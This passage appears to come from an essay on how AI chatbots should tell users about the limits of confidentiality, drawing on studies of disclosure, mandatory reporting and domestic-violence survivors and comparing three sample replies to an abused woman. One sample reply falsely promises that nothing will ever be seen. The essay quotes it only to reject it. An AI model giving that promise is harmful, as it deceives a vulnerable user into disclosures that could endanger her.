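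Seventeen participants had only vague ideas about how companies stored or used what they wrote, and 13 never read privacy policies. Thirteen participants worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might see their chats, yet nobody wanted to stop using the chatbot. About half found professional help too expensive or hard to get, and one trans woman in a rural area had no friends she could talk to.

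Interviews with 21 people can't show how common these beliefs are. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 people, who on average disagreed that chatbot conversations stay private. Many of them discussed sensitive topics with ChatGPT anyway. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a survey of 846 adults in China about using chatbots for health advice. Many disclosed personal information despite their concerns, partly for convenience and partly because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the chatbot would keep it confidential.

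These results are compatible, because someone can distrust AI companies in general and still be wrong about a particular protection. For example, they may suspect that a company trains on their chats but think that health privacy law keeps those chats out of court. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who used chatbots for mental health, found that those who knew more about companies' data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful.

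For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder and had all been in therapy. Participants had little to say when asked about privacy. Some had told a chatbot things they kept from their therapists. One man said he felt free to tell ChatGPT such things because "I know it wouldn't judge me".

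Purohit and Heuer infer that many people don't know their rights to medical confidentiality. That may be true, but the interviews didn't test it. Shame explains this man's choice better, because a therapist's duty of confidentiality keeps other people from finding out but doesn't spare him the embarrassment of telling the therapist.

People can confide in a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Most did not think a chatbot could care about them as a human does, but they still disclosed more sensitive information because it seemed to understand them and gave useful help. These users would learn little from the reminders, required by some state laws, that a chatbot is not human.

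### A trial of two promises to teenagers

The best experiment on whether people disclose less when told the limits of confidentiality is almost 30 years old and involves doctors. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues studied 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student listened to a randomly assigned recording of a visit in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

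Either promise made students somewhat more willing to talk. Of those who heard one, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard nothing about confidentiality. The promises had a larger effect on whether students would come back.

| What the doctor promised | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 93 of 175 (53%) |
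| Confidentiality with exceptions | 122 of 196 (62%) |
| Complete confidentiality | 137 of 190 (72%) |

Stating the exceptions therefore lowered the doctor's result by ten percentage points, which supports the fear that honesty drives patients away. But the doctor who stated exceptions still did nine points better than the one who avoided the subject. The nine-point gap is less certain, because a simple test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.08.

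The students heard a recording and imagined what they would do, and most of them probably had no urgent secret. The trial can't show what a frightened person does, or how a teenager feels when a doctor who promised complete confidentiality calls her parents.

Being honest about confidentiality may be harder for an AI company than for a doctor. A doctor can promise to keep almost everything confidential and then name a few exceptions. An ordinary AI assistant has to tell users that its company keeps the chat, that staff may read it, and that the company may share it. This offers so little assurance that it could put off more people than a doctor's exceptions do. But users who already doubt that their chats are private may be less surprised.

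### How the wording of a warning matters

Survey researchers also need people to answer sensitive questions honestly, and they have tested many ways of describing confidentiality. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a 1995 review of experiments by Singer and colleagues, found that stronger assurances did not generally make people more likely to respond, though they helped slightly when the questions were sensitive. A later review, *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, includes a trial with 25,000 people in which an assurance of confidentiality raised the odds of a reply by a third. If 40% of people would have replied without the assurance, about 47% would have replied with it.

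*Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation* (2010), by Couper, Singer and colleagues, is more useful for writing a warning. Participants read invitations to imaginary surveys and rated how likely they would be to take part. One invitation asked the reader to imagine having cheated on a partner. The interviewer promised confidentiality, then admitted there was a one in ten chance that someone would connect the reader's name with the answers. The invitation added that the relationship might end if the partner found out.

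In an earlier experiment that gave the odds without describing any harm, the odds made little difference to people who saw only one invitation. When the invitations described the harm, people were less willing to take part at a risk of one in ten than at one in a million. Mentioning the harm also reduced participation in an experiment with a real mail survey.

A notice that "authorized personnel may access your content" mentions possible access but not the harm that could follow, and people may read past it. If a company finds that its notice doesn't discourage anyone, users may have accepted the risk, or they may not have thought about what could happen. The company would have to ask them to find out.

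A warning should describe a harm if it is fairly likely and the user can do something about it, such as a husband finding the conversation on her phone. Warning about every possible harm, including hackers breaking into a data center, would frighten people about things that are unlikely to happen.

Even raising the subject of privacy makes people slightly less willing to take part. When Couper and colleagues asked people a few questions about privacy first, average willingness fell by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The topic of the invitation mattered much more. Willingness was almost three points lower for invitations about sex or money than for those about leisure or work.

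### What survivors did when someone warned them

The evidence closest to the woman's situation comes from a short survey that the National Domestic Violence Hotline invited people to take while they waited to chat. The survey ran for six weeks in spring 2015. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the answers of 2,462 adult survivors.

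Of these survivors, 35% had at some point avoided asking someone for help because they feared the law would require that person to report what they said. They most often avoided telling relatives or friends. Many feared that the authorities would arrest their partner or take their children. One wrote that "he would go to jail and get out and kill me".

About 15% had asked someone for help and been told that the person would have to report what they said. Of these 341 people, 60.7% changed what they shared. Roughly a third of those who explained the change had held back information or described what happened inaccurately, and 22.7% had stopped seeking help, at least from the person who warned them. One survivor wrote, "I did not disclose the most important problems, domestic violence and abuse." Only 2.5% said the warning led them to share everything and deliberately trigger a report.

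These figures are a serious objection to warnings, and Lippy and colleagues conclude that programs should reconsider policies that encourage them, but NNEDV advises programs to explain the limits at the start of every chat. The survey can't show which is better for survivors because it has no comparison group of people who talked to a mandatory reporter without a warning.

When someone reported what a survivor had said, 51.2% of survivors said the report made things much worse, and only 1.8% said it made things much better. Many survivors who held back after a warning may therefore have avoided harm. The warning worked as intended, and the damage came from the duty to report, which forced them to choose between getting help and staying in control.

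The survey has other limits. Everyone in it had contacted the Hotline, so it missed people whom a warning had stopped from talking to anyone, and those who found enough help elsewhere. Fewer than 40% of the people invited took part. The researchers also disclose that they have seen state intervention harm survivors, though they took steps to keep this from distorting their analysis.

More than a quarter of those who described their warnings had received them from friends or relatives. In 18 states at the time, every adult had to report suspected child abuse, so some of these warnings were correct. Others may have come from people who misunderstood the law and needlessly frightened survivors. An assistant could do the same to far more people if it routinely told users that it "may be required to report" abuse.

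### Whether people in danger should hear the limits

The case against warning people is strongest for a suicidal man who has told nobody else. If he reads that staff may see his chat, he may close it and lose the only conversation he was willing to have. On this argument, that serious and immediate harm outweighs the protection a warning offers, because the company will probably never give his chat to anyone, since governments obtain very few users' chats.

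Someone who discloses a secret because of a false belief about confidentiality hasn't consented to what happens to it. If the truth would change their decision, keeping quiet takes that decision away from them, and if it wouldn't, telling them does little harm. The risk is also broader than the chance of a government request, since a reviewer may read the chat, the company may alert someone, or a relative may find it on the user's phone.

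The reply is convincing when a user asks for secrecy, because the assistant can't avoid the subject without misleading him. It is weaker when he hasn't asked, because an unrequested warning at the wrong moment could harm him. Someone who has just swallowed pills needs an ambulance before an explanation of data retention. The assistant should first ask about immediate danger and tell him how to get help, then briefly mention the limits in the same message. That order is a judgment that none of these studies tested.

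A company can also make the choice easier by giving up its discretion to report violence against an adult user. Its assistant could then leave the police out of most warnings to survivors. Mandatory reporters don't have this option because the law requires them to report, whereas AI companies have mostly chosen the powers they reserve.

### When a warning should come

A notice at sign-up reaches every user without interrupting anyone in distress. But most of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed never read privacy policies, and a user may confide in the assistant months after signing up. The existence of a policy can also mislead people. Kwesi and colleagues cite surveys by Joseph Turow in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other sites and companies.

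If the assistant explains the limits only when asked, the woman hears them while she is paying attention. But people who feel no need to ask, including those who think HIPAA already protects them, won't hear them. And by the time the woman asks, she has already made her first disclosure.

A better moment is after she has typed the message but before it leaves her device. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a panel that works this way and tested it with ten computer science students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*. The students used a copy of ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as writing emails and summarizing documents. When a student pressed send, software in the browser checked the message for names, addresses and other identifying details. If it found any, it held the message and offered to remove the details, make them vaguer or replace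 them with false ones. The student could also send the message unchanged.

In the first session, the students worked without the panel and showed little concern for privacy as they concentrated on their tasks. When they used the panel in the second session, they protected more information, sometimes by editing details themselves. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Practice may explain some of the change, since every student used the panel second, and the private details came from the researchers' tasks.

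The panel also would not have reacted to "My husband hits me", which contains no name or address. A company would need software on the device that recognizes disclosures of abuse or suicidal thoughts. The software would miss some disclosures and interrupt people who were only writing a story. The notice would also have to be discreet, because a box reading "You seem to be describing domestic violence" could endanger the user if her husband saw the screen. "Before you send this, see who can read your chats" would be safer.

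Nine of Kwesi's 21 participants wanted something similar, such as a privacy prompt or a disappearing chat when the conversation turned to mental health. One pointed out that "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN", a tool that hides a user's IP address. The prompt should therefore offer a private or temporary chat in one tap, and let the user send the message just as easily if she doesn't want to stop.

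It is probably best to use all three moments, each for a different purpose. The sign-up notice can contain the details, a prompt before the first sensitive message can give the main point, and the assistant can answer questions whenever they come. The prompt should not appear before every sensitive message, because people would soon dismiss it without reading.

### Three replies to the woman's message

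Suppose the company has no such prompt, and the assistant receives "Promise you won't tell anyone. My husband hits me." It could reply with an absolute promise:

> I promise. Whatever you tell me stays between us, and nobody else will ever see it.

This promise is clear, but in an ordinary chat it is false. It might also be the most likely to keep her talking, because in the trial with teenagers, the doctor who promised complete confidentiality persuaded the most students to return. But the better it works, the more harm it can do, because she may go on to name the town where her sister lives and the date she plans to leave.

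A company's lawyers might prefer a reply like this:

> Communications with this service are not confidential or legally privileged, and HIPAA does not apply. We may keep and review your content, and share it with service providers, professional advisers, law enforcement and other third parties, to comply with legal process, enforce our terms, improve our services, or protect anyone's rights, property or safety. We may keep content you delete where necessary for legal, security or operational reasons. How long we keep content depends on your account type and settings. We advise against submitting anything you would not want a third party to see. Our Privacy Policy and Terms of Use give further details.

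Every sentence could be true, but the reply never mentions her husband, the person most likely to read the chat. Its length also makes it hard to take in. Some of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed found long answers overwhelming when anxious, and one complained, "Sometimes it's just too much text". Many survivors would probably give up on the conversation, because the reply is written to protect the company when she has just disclosed violence. This is a judgment, though the survivors who stopped seeking help after a warning make it more plausible.

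A third reply could give her the main limits, a safer place to talk and a way to hide the chat:

> I'm sorry he's hurting you. I can't promise this stays secret. He could find it on your phone, and the company's staff may read it and could share it with the police or a court. Advocates at the National Domestic Violence Hotline (800-799-7233) have much stricter confidentiality rules, if you can call without him knowing. You can delete this chat from your history, but the company may keep a copy for a while.

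This statement is true of ordinary chats with the main assistants and leaves out only details that she can ask about later. It mentions her husband first because he is the most immediate danger. A company that had given up the power to call the police about her could shorten it.

Its likely effect is harder to judge. The trial gives some reason to think that stating the limits honestly is better than avoiding the subject, but the doctor could offer more confidentiality than an AI system can. Some women would probably stop writing, and a few of them might not call the Hotline either. Despite this real drawback, the reply is still the best of the three, because a woman who continues will know enough to decide what to leave out.

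The assistant could keep more of them talking by adding, "You can leave out names and places, and I can still help." Ten of Kwesi's participants already took precautions, mostly by leaving out such details, and said this made them much more comfortable talking about their feelings. Leaving out details would keep the woman's sister's address out of the record, though the company would still know whose account it was.

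A company could test different versions of the honest reply with volunteers, including survivors who are no longer in danger. It should measure whether they would keep talking, then ask who they think could read the chat. A version fails if half of them believe nobody could read it, even if they would all keep talking.
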